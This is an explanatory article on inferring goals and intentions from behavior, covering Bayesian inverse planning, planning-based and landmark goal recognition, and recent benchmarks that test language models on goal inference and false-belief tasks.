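# Inferring goals and intentions from observed behavior with language models

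## What does it mean to infer a goal from behavior?

Goal inference means using an agent's behavior to work out what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a character in a computer game. People make such inferences all day, mostly without noticing. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman walking down a street who pauses, turns and starts running the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go. She may have just dropped a letter in a mailbox and be rushing to her next errand. Or she may be an erratic walker who will eventually reach her original destination. Her movements fit all three explanations, yet an onlooker will usually favor one, and will abandon that explanation if she stops at a bus stop.

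Psychologists and computer scientists spent years developing formal accounts of the ability to infer goals from behavior before anyone tested it in large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers now study how well these models infer goals, along with vision-language models, which also take in images or video. Most of the vocabulary they use comes from the earlier work.

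A *goal* is the outcome an agent is trying to bring about, such as getting a letter into the post. An *intention* is the plan the agent has settled on for reaching that goal, such as running back to the mailbox on the corner rather than looking for another near the station. A *belief* is whatever the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly, such as that the last collection is at five. *Desire* is a looser word for how much an agent values an outcome, whether or not she is pursuing it. An *action trace* is the ordered record of what an observer saw the agent do. It can have gaps, as when a parked van hides the agent for half a block. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason with those attributions. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that find sequences of actions, call goal inference *goal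 recognition*.

Inferring goals from behavior matters for AI because people leave much of what they want unsaid. A household robot or software assistant that learns what someone wants by observing their behavior has to infer the aim behind it, and if it infers the wrong aim, pursuing it more skillfully does not help. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) consider understanding human social inference critical to designing agents that people can trust to see a situation as they do.

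### Running a planner backwards

Any stretch of behavior is compatible with many goals, so an observer needs some assumption about how goals produce actions. The usual assumption is that agents act efficiently. Even infants seem to assume this. Baker and colleagues review experiments in which babies of six to twelve months watched simple shapes move around a screen and expected a shape to keep taking the most efficient route to its goal, even after the surroundings changed.

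A fuller version of the assumption is that agents weigh rewards against effort. Psychologists call this the naive utility calculus, "naive" because it is the theory ordinary people apply to one another. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe it as a long-standing key principle in accounts of intuitive psychology, and report that children reason this way about beliefs and desires by the age of five. Under this theory, effort is evidence of how much someone values a goal. For example, someone who walks past a nearby café to reach another one ten minutes away presumably likes the second café enough more to justify the walk.

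Bayesian inverse planning makes a calculation out of this. The observer begins with a list of candidate goals and gives each a *prior*, its probability before the agent has done anything. For each candidate the observer then runs a *planner*, a program that computes which actions would achieve a given goal from a given situation. The planner's output yields the *likelihood*: how probable the observed actions would be if the agent really had that goal. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the probability of the goal once the actions are in:

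P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the product on the right for every candidate, then divides each product by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

One piece is missing. A planner finds the best action, and real agents don't always take it. So most of these models use a noisy-rational choice rule, also known as softmax or Boltzmann choice:

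P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here the value of an action is how well it serves the goal, typically the negative of the total cost of reaching the goal when the agent starts with that action. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the agent prefers better actions. When β is zero, the agent picks at random, and when β is large, it takes the best action almost every time.

For example, a man stands in a corridor with a café five steps to his left and a library five steps to his right. Both destinations are equally likely at first, each step has a reward of −1, and β = 1. He steps left. If he wants the café, stepping left begins a five-step trip, while stepping right would begin a seven-step trip because he would have to turn back. The difference in value is 2, so a man going to the café is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to step left as right, which gives the left step a probability of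 0.88. By the same reasoning, a man going to the library steps left with probability 0.12. The ratio of these two probabilities is also e², so the step moves the odds in favor of the café from even to 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. A second step left multiplies the odds by e² again, to about 55 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

If the man had turned round after his first step and come back, the two steps would have cancelled out and left the odds even. If the observer had initially thought the library three times as likely as the café, one step to the left would have raised the café's probability to only 0.71. The choice of β matters as much as either the path or the prior. A single step raises the café's probability to 0.98 at β = 2 and to 0.73 at β = 0.5, while at β = 0 the observer learns nothing however far the man walks. The rule also assumes that small mistakes are common and large ones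 rare, so people who err in some other way can mislead the observer badly.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing sixteen volunteers animations of "aliens" moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. The researchers then compared those ratings with the predictions of several versions of the model. A version in which the agent has a single fixed goal correlated with the human ratings at 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match), and a version in which the agent occasionally changes its goal correlated at 0.97.

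That figure is less impressive given that a crude rule with no planning in it scored 0.96. The rule takes the agent's goal to be whatever it last moved toward. On most paths the two make the same predictions, because most paths clearly lead toward one thing. Their predictions differ when the alien's earlier moves matter. In some mazes, the alien walked around a wall instead of taking a short cut to B through a gap in it. By the tenth step its latest moves pointed equally at A and B, yet the volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely, apparently because an alien bound for B would have used the gap. The inverse planning models reproduce that judgment, unlike the crude rule. In a further experiment, sixteen volunteers saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal model scored 0.95, the crude rule 0.91, and the fixed-goal model 0.57.

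The fixed-goal model matched people's judgments best at β = 0.5, which treats the aliens as rather sloppy, while the changing-goal model did best at β = 2 in the same experiment. A model with a single fixed goal can explain a detour only as noise, so behavior caused by goals it leaves out lowers the fitted β. Likewise, if the hypotheses about the woman in the street don't include "she changed her mind" and "she had an errand", the only explanation left is that she is erratic.

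### The same walk, a different wish

So far the agent has known everything the observer knows, but real people often don't. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday morning and finds it locked. The natural explanation is that he wants a book and wrongly thinks the library is open, but he may be nearly certain that it is closed and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he arrives after hours with a book due back tomorrow, he probably knows the doors are locked and is heading for the night drop box.

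A weak desire and a confident belief can produce the same behavior as a strong desire and a doubtful belief. Suppose walking to the library takes Harold 5 units of effort. If a book is worth 10 to him and he thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the library is open, his expected reward is 9. A book worth 90 and a 10 percent chance also give 9. He sets off in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the walk which one is true. If the library is probably closed, an observer who assumes that Harold knows the opening hours will infer that he badly wants the book, or that he has some stranger goal. This is why psychologists test theory of mind in children with stories about someone who holds a false belief.

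The remedy is to infer beliefs and desires together. The observer estimates how likely the actions are under each pairing of a belief with a desire, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each pair is. Baker and colleagues tried this in a scenario that became standard. A hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one of the spots from his office door. He sees the Korean truck, walks past it, rounds the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. On this reading, his goal was a truck that never appears in the scene, so a rule that equates his goal with the object he is heading toward would miss it.

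The experiment's formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes an agent that has to act without seeing the whole situation and updates its beliefs as it observes more. The model's estimates of what the student wanted correlated at 0.90 with ratings from sixteen people, and its estimates of what he had believed correlated at 0.76. For a simplified model in which the student always knows where the trucks are, the correlations were 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs.

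A larger version followed six years later. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the inference for a single action as a product:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

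The product is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the prior over the agent's initial beliefs, his desires, and the state of the world. In a given situation, the agent sees whatever is in his line of sight and updates his beliefs. He then chooses an action based on his new beliefs and his desires, following the noisy-rational rule. The model observes the action and works backward through these steps to infer the agent's beliefs and desires and the state of the world.

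The table gives the correlations with human ratings over 73 food-truck scenarios.

| Model in the 2017 study | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The row for free walking, where the model leaves out effort, directly supports the naive utility calculus. Without effort, the model loses most of its ability to infer beliefs, because a long detour no longer reveals anything about what the walker hoped to find.

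The row for motion cues is more awkward for the full model, because a rule with no mental states does just as well on beliefs. Baker and colleagues reply that this rule needed ten weights fitted to the human answers, and that its predictions fall into two clusters with little variation within either. They also ran a second experiment, which is better evidence because nobody had designed the model for its task. Volunteers knew the agent's tastes and had to work out from his path where three hidden food carts stood. The full model correlated with people's answers at 0.91, and the motion rule, now with 48 fitted weights, at 0.61.

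There are still reasons to be cautious about the headline numbers. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, and the 0.91 for desires comes almost entirely from differences between types. Within a type, the model predicts almost none of the variation in desire ratings. Baker and colleagues also excluded five scenarios in which no combination of beliefs and desires would make the path sensible. In the 2011 experiment, such paths had produced most of the model's largest errors. Finally, the numbers measure only agreement with human observers, because the student is a shape on a screen and has no real lunch preferences to check the inferences against.

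### Goal recognition as planning

In automated planning, there is a fact about which goal produced the behavior, because researchers choose the goal themselves. They generate a plan for it, hide the goal and some of the actions, and check whether a program can recover what they hid. Most earlier programs compared the observed actions with a handwritten library of plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaces the library with a formal description of the domain (what each action requires and what it changes). The method also takes the starting situation, a list of possible goals, and a sequence of observed actions that may have gaps. A goal stays on the list if at least one of the lowest-cost plans for it contains the observed actions in the observed order. To check this, a planner computes the lowest cost of reaching the goal with and without the requirement to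 include those actions in that order, and the goal passes if the two costs are equal.

In one of their examples, an agent rearranges a pile of six lettered blocks into a tower that spells *year*, *yeast* or *tray*. The observer sees the agent take T off A, later take R off E, and later still pick up T. The cheapest plan for each word costs 14. The cheapest plan that includes the three observed actions still costs 14 for *tray* but more for *year* and *yeast*, so the word must be *tray*.

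The weakness is easy to see. If the agent wastes a single move, the true goal can vanish from the list. A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. For each goal G and observed trace O, a planner now solves two problems: the cheapest way to reach G that includes O, and the cheapest way that does not. Call the first cost minus the second Δ. Then

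P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β × Δ)

This applies the noisy-rational rule to whole plans instead of single steps. In the corridor, every route to the café includes that first step to the left, so a café-goer is certain to take it, while for a library-goer Δ is 2. After that step, the probability that the person is going to the café is 0.89, almost the same as the 0.88 from the step-by-step rule.

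The paper on the probabilistic method illustrates it with a walker on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations. He wanders so much that his path isn't the shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 method would rule out all six. The probabilistic method gives the highest probability to A, B and C for the first three steps, to C and D after the seventh, and only to E, the true destination, after the eleventh.

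The formula is an approximation. It compares only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't, and ignores how many plans there are of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, those actions should be a third as likely as their absence, but the formula treats the two as equally likely. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and defend the approximation for cases where better plans are far more likely than worse ones.

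The planner needs no changes, so goal recognition benefits from every improvement in planning. But recognition can be slow, because with 20 possible words in the blocks domain, each recognition problem requires solving 40 planning problems. A planner guaranteed to find optimal plans took about 1,200 to 2,100 seconds on average, and the true goal was always among its top-ranked answers. A greedy planner took about 53 seconds, but it ranked the true goal on top in only 54 percent of cases when half of the actions were visible.

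Ramírez and Geffner later extended their work to agents with incomplete information. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* infers a probability distribution over the goals of an agent whose actions have uncertain effects and who cannot see the full state of the world. This brought the planning work close to the food-truck model. The method still assumes that the agent and observer share the same model of the world, except that the observer doesn't know the agent's goal.

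Another line of work gets its speed by hardly planning at all during recognition. A *landmark* is a fact or an action that no plan for a given goal can avoid. Whoever means to post a letter must at some point be at a mailbox, whatever route she takes. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, state the resulting score for landmark actions, with L(G) standing for the set of landmarks of goal G:

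score(G, O) = (number of landmarks in L(G) that appear in O) / (number of landmarks in L(G))

The program picks the goal with the highest score. In the corridor, each of the five steps to the café is a landmark for the café, so after two steps the café scores 0.4 and the library scores 0. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but a fast approximation exists. The program needs to run it only once per problem, and after that it does little more than count the landmarks reached.

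*Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2016) reported that its method was an order of magnitude faster than earlier ones and substantially more accurate. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) more modestly claims much faster recognition than other leading techniques, with comparable and often higher accuracy. In the four domains Gusmão and colleagues used, the landmark method's answer included the true goal 45 percent of the time when a tenth of the actions were visible, and 99 percent of the time when all of them were.

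Counting landmarks does not account for backtracking. Suppose the man in the corridor takes two steps toward the café, turns, walks back to the middle and takes two steps toward the library. The simple score is then 0.4 for both places, because it still counts the landmarks he passed before turning back. Bayesian inverse planning at β = 1 gives the library a probability of 0.98.

Both traditions are closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function (a numerical description of what the agent values) from its behavior, assuming that the behavior is roughly optimal for that function. Goal inference as described here is the case where the observer chooses from a list of candidate goals. Gelpí and colleagues note that all of theory of mind can be treated as inverse reinforcement learning.

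### What someone has to write down first

All these methods start from material that a person has prepared. The maze experiments had three lettered goals, the blocks problem had a fixed set of words, and in each case a researcher had spelled out what every action does. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, observe that inverse planning needs a model of the world for the agent to plan over, and that researchers have often either defined it precisely in advance or had a program learn it through extensive exploration. Gelpí and colleagues point out that the researcher usually also has to list by hand the mental states the system can consider. That list is quick to write for food trucks, but for a stranger in a kitchen, who might be making dinner, clearing up, looking for her keys or hiding a birthday present, it isn't clear where it would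 end.

The other limit is computation. In the 2011 food-truck study, the student's liking for each truck could take seven values, so three trucks gave 343 possible sets of tastes, and Baker and colleagues had to solve a separate planning problem for each. Four trucks would give 2,401 sets, and ten would give more than 280 million. Each planning problem can also be hard to solve. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and Gusmão and colleagues note that recognizing goals through planning is no easier. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that computing beliefs and desires jointly, as they do, could become intractable in more complex settings, but say that approximate solvers can handle problems with millions of states.

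Language models seemed to offer a way around at least the first of these limits. They are trained on a great deal of text about what people do and why, so they can propose goals that researchers did not think to list, and Gelpí and colleagues use them for this. Ying and colleagues use one to translate a plain-English description of a scene into code that a planner can run. The simplest approach is to skip the planner and ask the model directly what the person's goal is. Gelpí and colleagues are wary of this because earlier tests found that small changes to a theory-of-mind puzzle could drastically lower a language model's score.

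## Can a language model name the goal when it is shown only the actions?

The most direct test is to give a language model the same input as a goal recognition program and ask it to name the goal without help from a planner. In May 2026 Gusmão and colleagues did this with four models in four standard planning domains. Each prompt contained a formal description of what every action requires and changes, the starting situation, a list of candidate goals, and the actions an agent had taken. The models received no examples and no training on the task, a setup known as *zero-shot*. The researchers showed them 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 percent of the actions and compared their answers with those of the landmark method, which counts how many of a goal's unavoidable steps have appeared.

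More than half of the problems come from Blocks World, and each has about 20 candidate towers. Driverlog, a delivery domain with drivers, trucks and packages, has about seven candidates per problem and plans of about 22 actions. Dock-Worker Robots has about as many candidates as Driverlog, but its plans have about 52 actions. Campus is the easy domain, with two candidates and plans of about five actions.

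### What counts as a right answer

Each model had to give every candidate goal a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and then list the goal or goals with the highest score. An answer was correct if the list included the true goal.

This rule is standard in the field, and it rewards hedging. On Campus, GPT-4o was 100 percent accurate with only a tenth of the actions visible, but it returned an average of 1.9 goals out of a possible two.

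Precision corrects for this. An answer that includes the true goal scores 1 divided by the number of goals on the list, and any other answer scores 0. Precision is therefore the chance that an observer who picks one goal at random from the model's list picks the true one. Blind guessing scores, on average, 1 divided by the number of candidates, or about 10 percent across these problems, however many goals it returns.

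In the table, the first figure in each pair is for 10 percent of the actions and the second is for all of them. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and the token column gives the range across all five levels.

| | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Goals returned | Output tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8 → 98.8 | 39.4 → 89.1 | 1.3 → 1.2 | none |
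| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 → 96.9 | 27.6 → 94.2 | 4.9 → 1.3 | 6,800–11,200 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 → 78.5 | 14.9 → 66.3 | 4.6 → 1.3 | 1,100–1,200 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 → 44.8 | 16.4 → 32.1 | 4.1 → 1.8 | 900–1,000 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 → 24.5 | 3.0 → 23.9 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 13,700–18,900 |

GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model that the researchers ran on their own machine. With a tenth of the actions visible, it has much higher accuracy than the landmark method but lower precision, because it typically returns about five goals where the landmark method returns one. With all the actions visible, the two are close, and their accuracy differs by only three problems out of 163.

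GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 32 percent as it saw more actions, then returned to its starting level. The results differed by domain. In Blocks World, its list shrank from 5.3 goals to 2.0 while its accuracy barely changed, so it was making some use of the extra actions. In Dock-Worker Robots, its precision with the entire plan in view was 13 percent, about the same as guessing among seven candidates.

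Qwen scored 80, 0, 7, 100 and 0 percent on Campus, from the sparsest evidence to the fullest. Random guessing would be expected to score above 0 on problems with two candidates. Qwen often returned an empty answer, and once, after some 12,000 tokens, it returned only a sentence about putting x on a table. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well it infers goals.

### *Cut* or *curt*

In one Blocks World problem from the study's appendix, a stronger model makes a mistake despite having all the evidence. Blocks U, T, R, K and C stand separately on a table, next to a small tower of S on A on H. The agent's entire plan is to pick up U, stack it on T, pick up C, and stack it on U. The new tower spells *cut* from top to bottom. The candidate goals include both *cut* and *curt*.

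GPT-5.4 followed the moves without error and noted in its explanation that every condition of *cut* already held. It still gave its highest score to *curt*, because it took the agent to be partway through a larger tower. But in *curt* the R sits between U and T, so the agent would have to take C and U off again, put R on T and rebuild. That takes ten more actions, while building *curt* from scratch would have taken six. With equal priors and β = 1, the probabilistic method of Ramírez and Geffner, which already allows for unseen moves, favors *cut* by about 49 to 1.

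The prompt described the list as actions the agent had performed, without indicating whether the agent had finished. An observer who knew the list was complete could have ruled out *curt* at once, since R never moved. Whenever all the actions are visible, such an observer only has to track the blocks correctly and check which candidates are true at the end. The scores at 100 percent therefore largely measure how well a model tracks the blocks. In a ten-block problem, GPT-5.4 also got one block out of order and chose the wrong tower.

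### Evidence or thinking time?

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how well they integrate new evidence, and that GPT-4o relies on its prior knowledge of the domain. The scores are consistent with that conclusion, but they could also differ because some models did much more computation before answering.

GPT-OSS-20B used roughly 7,000 to 11,000 output tokens on each problem, while GPT-5.4 used about 1,200. GPT-5.4 probably did little reasoning before answering, because GPT-4o used about 900 tokens on much the same required output, a score for each candidate and an explanation. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason first has to score twenty towers without having traced any of the moves.

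The researchers chose that order to keep a model's explanation from influencing its answer. As a result, the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o is unable to use the evidence or just had no chance to work through it. Thinking time can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen wrote the most and did the worst. A cleaner test would be to run one model with several thinking budgets, or to ask for the explanation first, which Gusmão and colleagues list as a next step.

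They also found that GPT-4o's explanations didn't always match its scores. In one case GPT-4o wrote that the final state must have A on W and T on H, then endorsed a tower with O on W, to which it had given a score of 1.0. In another it wrote that the agent had put O on R and that goals containing this arrangement could be the target, yet it had scored every candidate equally. GPT-4o gave its scores first, so the explanations can't have guided them. The explanations are after-the-fact justifications and poor evidence of how the model arrived at its answer.

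The prompt also caused errors by not saying that some actions were missing. In one problem the visible actions were to take A off C, pick up P, and stack P on A. The agent can't pick up P right after taking A off C, because it is still holding A. GPT-5.4 worked around the gap and found the correct goal by picking the only candidate with P on A (the tower spells *paw*). GPT-OSS-20B once labeled a sequence with a similar gap inconsistent and gave all 21 candidates the same score. Qwen called another such sequence impossible and stopped there. One more sentence in the prompt might have prevented these failures. The landmark method avoids the problem because it only counts landmarks.

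It is also unclear what knowledge GPT-4o could be using in Blocks World. Many of the candidates are short English words, and nothing about words or blocks makes an agent more likely to build *cut* than *curt*. The order of the list is a more likely source of its errors. Gusmão and colleagues report that all four models handled candidates in the middle of the list worse and that GPT-4o tended to favor the first one, a pattern called *position bias*. Measuring how many errors it causes would require rerunning the problems with the candidates shuffled.

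The researchers ran each problem once per model, so small differences between scores mean little. They tested no Claude or Gemini model and nothing newer than GPT-5.4, so the results don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do.

### Goals seen through a pair of glasses

Everyday behavior, unlike a planning problem, doesn't come with a complete list of candidate goals or a precise record of what the agent did. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected 3,482 recordings, about 30 hours of data, from 363 participants wearing camera glasses. A model gets the video, the wearer's speech, descriptions of earlier recordings by the same person, and the contents of phone apps such as a calendar, with those contents generated by language models.

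The researchers scripted each recording so that the correct goal would be known. In one script, the wearer puts something in a recycling bin while a different kind of item sits in front of them. The correct goal is to look up whether the item in front of them can be recycled. "Goal" here means what the wearer would want a digital assistant to do next, which is narrower than the wearer's aim of getting rid of some rubbish.

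The researchers asked people and models to choose the goal from four options. When the wrong options resembled the right one, people were correct 93 percent of the time and the best model about 84 percent. With unrelated options, people were correct 97 percent of the time and the best model 91 percent. When the researchers asked models to state the goal freely, the best model produced a relevant goal only about 57 percent of the time. The best of the smaller models, which would suit a pair of glasses better, did so about 49 percent of the time.

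An earlier version of the paper by Veerabadran and colleagues, which used slightly fewer recordings, gives scores for individual models. Four of them show how much the form of the question matters.

| Model | Choosing from four goals | Stating the goal freely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.43 | 0.32 |

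The first two models tie when they choose the goal from a list and differ by five points when they write it themselves. The small Qwen model is far ahead of Llama at choosing but behind it at writing, so multiple-choice scores don't even rank the models correctly. The options reveal part of the answer. One question in the benchmark offers "search how to train a dog to sit" beside searches for dog videos, for tree care and for ways to memorize information. A model that has noticed a dog and some sort of lesson can pick the right option by elimination. To write the goal, it has to work out the search and its details without that help.

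Free answers are harder to score. Veerabadran and colleagues had another language model mark each one 1, 0.5 or 0 for relevance, so the 0.55 for GPT-4.1 is an average that includes half marks. They checked this judge by comparing its choice of the more relevant goal in pairs of answers with the choices of human raters. When it could see the correct goal and cues from the script, it agreed with the raters 76.8 percent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (75.2 percent). The human score of 93 percent comes from choosing between goals, so it doesn't show how well people would do at stating the goal themselves.

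Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning about goals. In one recording a man says he is looking for his keys, but the speech software returned an empty transcript, so the model never received the most useful evidence. In another, the large Qwen model could not tell what the wearer wanted and gave a stock answer, saving a memory. Extra information helped most when little of it was irrelevant. Models gained more from speech than from app contents or past recordings, which were mostly irrelevant, and the larger models were better at ignoring the irrelevant material.

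### What was the user trying to do?

Recordings of computer use are tidier than video because each click is a separate event and usually has a label. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) used recordings of people carrying out written instructions on websites and Android phones, which developers of software agents had already collected. The researchers showed models the screenshots and actions and asked them for the instruction.

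They scored the answers with a logical test. One description satisfies another if every reasonable way of carrying out the first also carries out the second. Buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies "purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh", but the reverse doesn't hold. Two descriptions match only if each satisfies the other.

| | Websites: match (%) | Android: match (%) |
|---|---|---|
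| People, against the original instruction | 80 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 59 |
| One person against another | 81 | 94 |

The models are two years old, and the samples are small (100 predictions per model and dataset, and 50 descriptions from each of two people). On Android, the two people agreed with each other 94 percent of the time (last row) but matched the true instruction only 76 percent of the time. They interpreted the evidence the same way, but it was incomplete. For example, if the instruction was to turn on the WiFi and the WiFi was already on, the recording shows someone opening the settings and doing nothing, so the natural description is "show WiFi settings".

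The models also made other errors. GPT-4 tended to be vague and to describe the user's steps instead of their purpose, starting about 12 percent of its website answers with "Navigate". Gemini tended to be too specific. Both sometimes included details in the goal that the user could have learned only while doing the task. For example, if a user whose task was to read recent news about Apple stock clicked on a particular article, a model might name that article as the goal.

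The follow-up *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit by splitting each description of a goal into facts. "Book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday" might contain three facts: the flight booking, the destination and the day. Precision is the share of predicted facts that are in the true goal, and recall is the share of true facts that are in the prediction. Cohen and colleagues used a small Gemini model to summarize each screen, then used a version of it trained for the task to infer the goal from the summaries. On websites, this method's combined score for precision and recall was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. On Android, both scored 0.63.

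How Cohen and colleagues handled evidence matters more here than the ranking. The small model's guesses about the user's purpose at each screen could mislead the second stage, so they had the model put its guesses in a separate field, which they deleted. Training the second stage on the original instructions taught it to invent details, because the instructions contained facts that the summaries lacked, so they removed those facts from the training answers. Without that step, precision on websites fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Even with it, 8 percent of the facts in the model's descriptions appeared in none of the summaries.

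They also had experts write new descriptions for 100 of the Android recordings. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 0.64 to 0.72 when measured against these descriptions. So part of the apparent error came from instructions that could not be inferred from the recordings.

All of this concerns people who had one task and finished it. *FC-MIR* (2025) objects that real phone use is full of redundant actions and often serves several purposes at once. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, come closer to these conditions with 67.5 hours of screen recordings from 54 novices working on open-ended tasks in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. The novices thought aloud as they worked, making remarks such as "I'll try another color". Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answer key from this narration and the researchers checked the draft, but the models under test saw only the video.

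Goals are hard to infer from actions alone. A user who repeatedly uses "undo" might be lost, or she might be carefully comparing two versions. When asked to choose a user's immediate goal from four options, the eight models scored between 43.8 and 71.4 percent, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet the highest. The correct answers are based on what people said while they worked, so they are better evidence of real goals than a script or an instruction.

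*Act2Intention* (2026), another recent benchmark, covers phone use. Its check is weaker because a wrong goal can still pass it. Ten students rated 90 sampled sequences on whether a real user might have the intention, whether the actions could achieve it, and whether it suited the user's profile.

### The cheapest truck

In one of the website recordings that Berkovitch and colleagues used, a user books a truck. The instruction was to book one with 12-inch wheels, and only one truck on the page had them. That truck was also the cheapest, and both human annotators wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck.

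That was the best guess given what they could see. Either goal would lead to the same booking, so the booking doesn't favor one over the other, and far more customers care about price than about wheel size. A click on a wheel-size filter, or a second page on which the cheapest truck had different wheels, would have helped distinguish the two goals, but thinking harder about the same recording would not.

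In the Apple example, a model makes the opposite mistake by giving too little weight to what people usually want. Suppose the page lists ten recent articles about the stock. A user who came for one particular article is certain to click on it, while a user who wants any recent news has a one in ten chance of doing so. The click therefore favors the specific goal by ten to one. But if people who want recent news are a hundred times as common as people who came for that article, the general goal is still ten times as likely as the specific one.

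A good observer has to combine both kinds of information. In one example from the wearable-camera benchmark, the wearer habitually follows a stretching routine from an app after a hard workout, which the model can learn only from earlier recordings. This time the wearer used an elliptical machine instead of running, which the model can learn only from the new video. It needs both facts to suggest the right routine.

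Models interpret evidence best when it is already in words. Berkovitch and colleagues found that both models they tested did well on Android tasks in which the user typed a search query, since the goal is practically written in the query. On tasks that changed a setting, the models often lost track of the order of events and got the final state wrong, reporting a switch as on when it was off. The human annotators made no such mistakes when the original goal was clear. GPT-5.4 made the same kind of error when it misplaced a block in the ten-block tower.

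## Can it infer what people want when they believe something false?

A woman crosses her kitchen and opens a cupboard that the observer knows is empty. As with Harold's walk to the locked library, the natural explanation is that she mistakenly thinks it contains something she wants, such as the coffee, which someone else moved this morning. This possibility never arises in the previous section's planning problems because the agent in them always has correct information, which people often lack.

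Psychologists use the *false-belief test*, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, to find out whether children can allow for such mistakes. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who understands that Sally didn't see the move says the basket, and children usually begin to give this answer between the ages of four and six. Sally's belief has to be false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is, without thinking about Sally.

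In the false-belief test, the child knows what Sally wants and what she has seen, and predicts what she will do. Goal inference needs the same understanding, but the observer sees only what a person does and has to work out both what the person wants and what they believe. A language model could therefore pass every false-belief test and still be poor at inferring goals.

### The transparent bag

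Michal Kosinski posted the first version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* in February 2023, and it started a long dispute. For the version published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so the models could not have memorized them. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review the dispute in the chapter *Understanding Large Language Models* and report that GPT-4 solved about as many of these tasks as six-year-old children do.

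Tomer Ullman replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one classic story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she can see the popcorn and no longer has a false belief. GPT-3.5 answered the original story correctly but not this one, and Ullman found many similar cases. He concluded that a model can give the right answer to a false-belief story without working out what the person in it knows.

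Ullman's examples came from an older model than GPT-4, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Later work put GPT-4 in between. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by Zhuang Chen and colleagues (2024), who wrote all their tasks from scratch and found that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. Max van Duijn and colleagues (2023) found that large models passed the standard story about what one character thinks another thinks, but did not always pass reworded versions. In their survey of this literature, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), Song, Han and Goodman conclude that models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many standard tests but still fail after simple changes.

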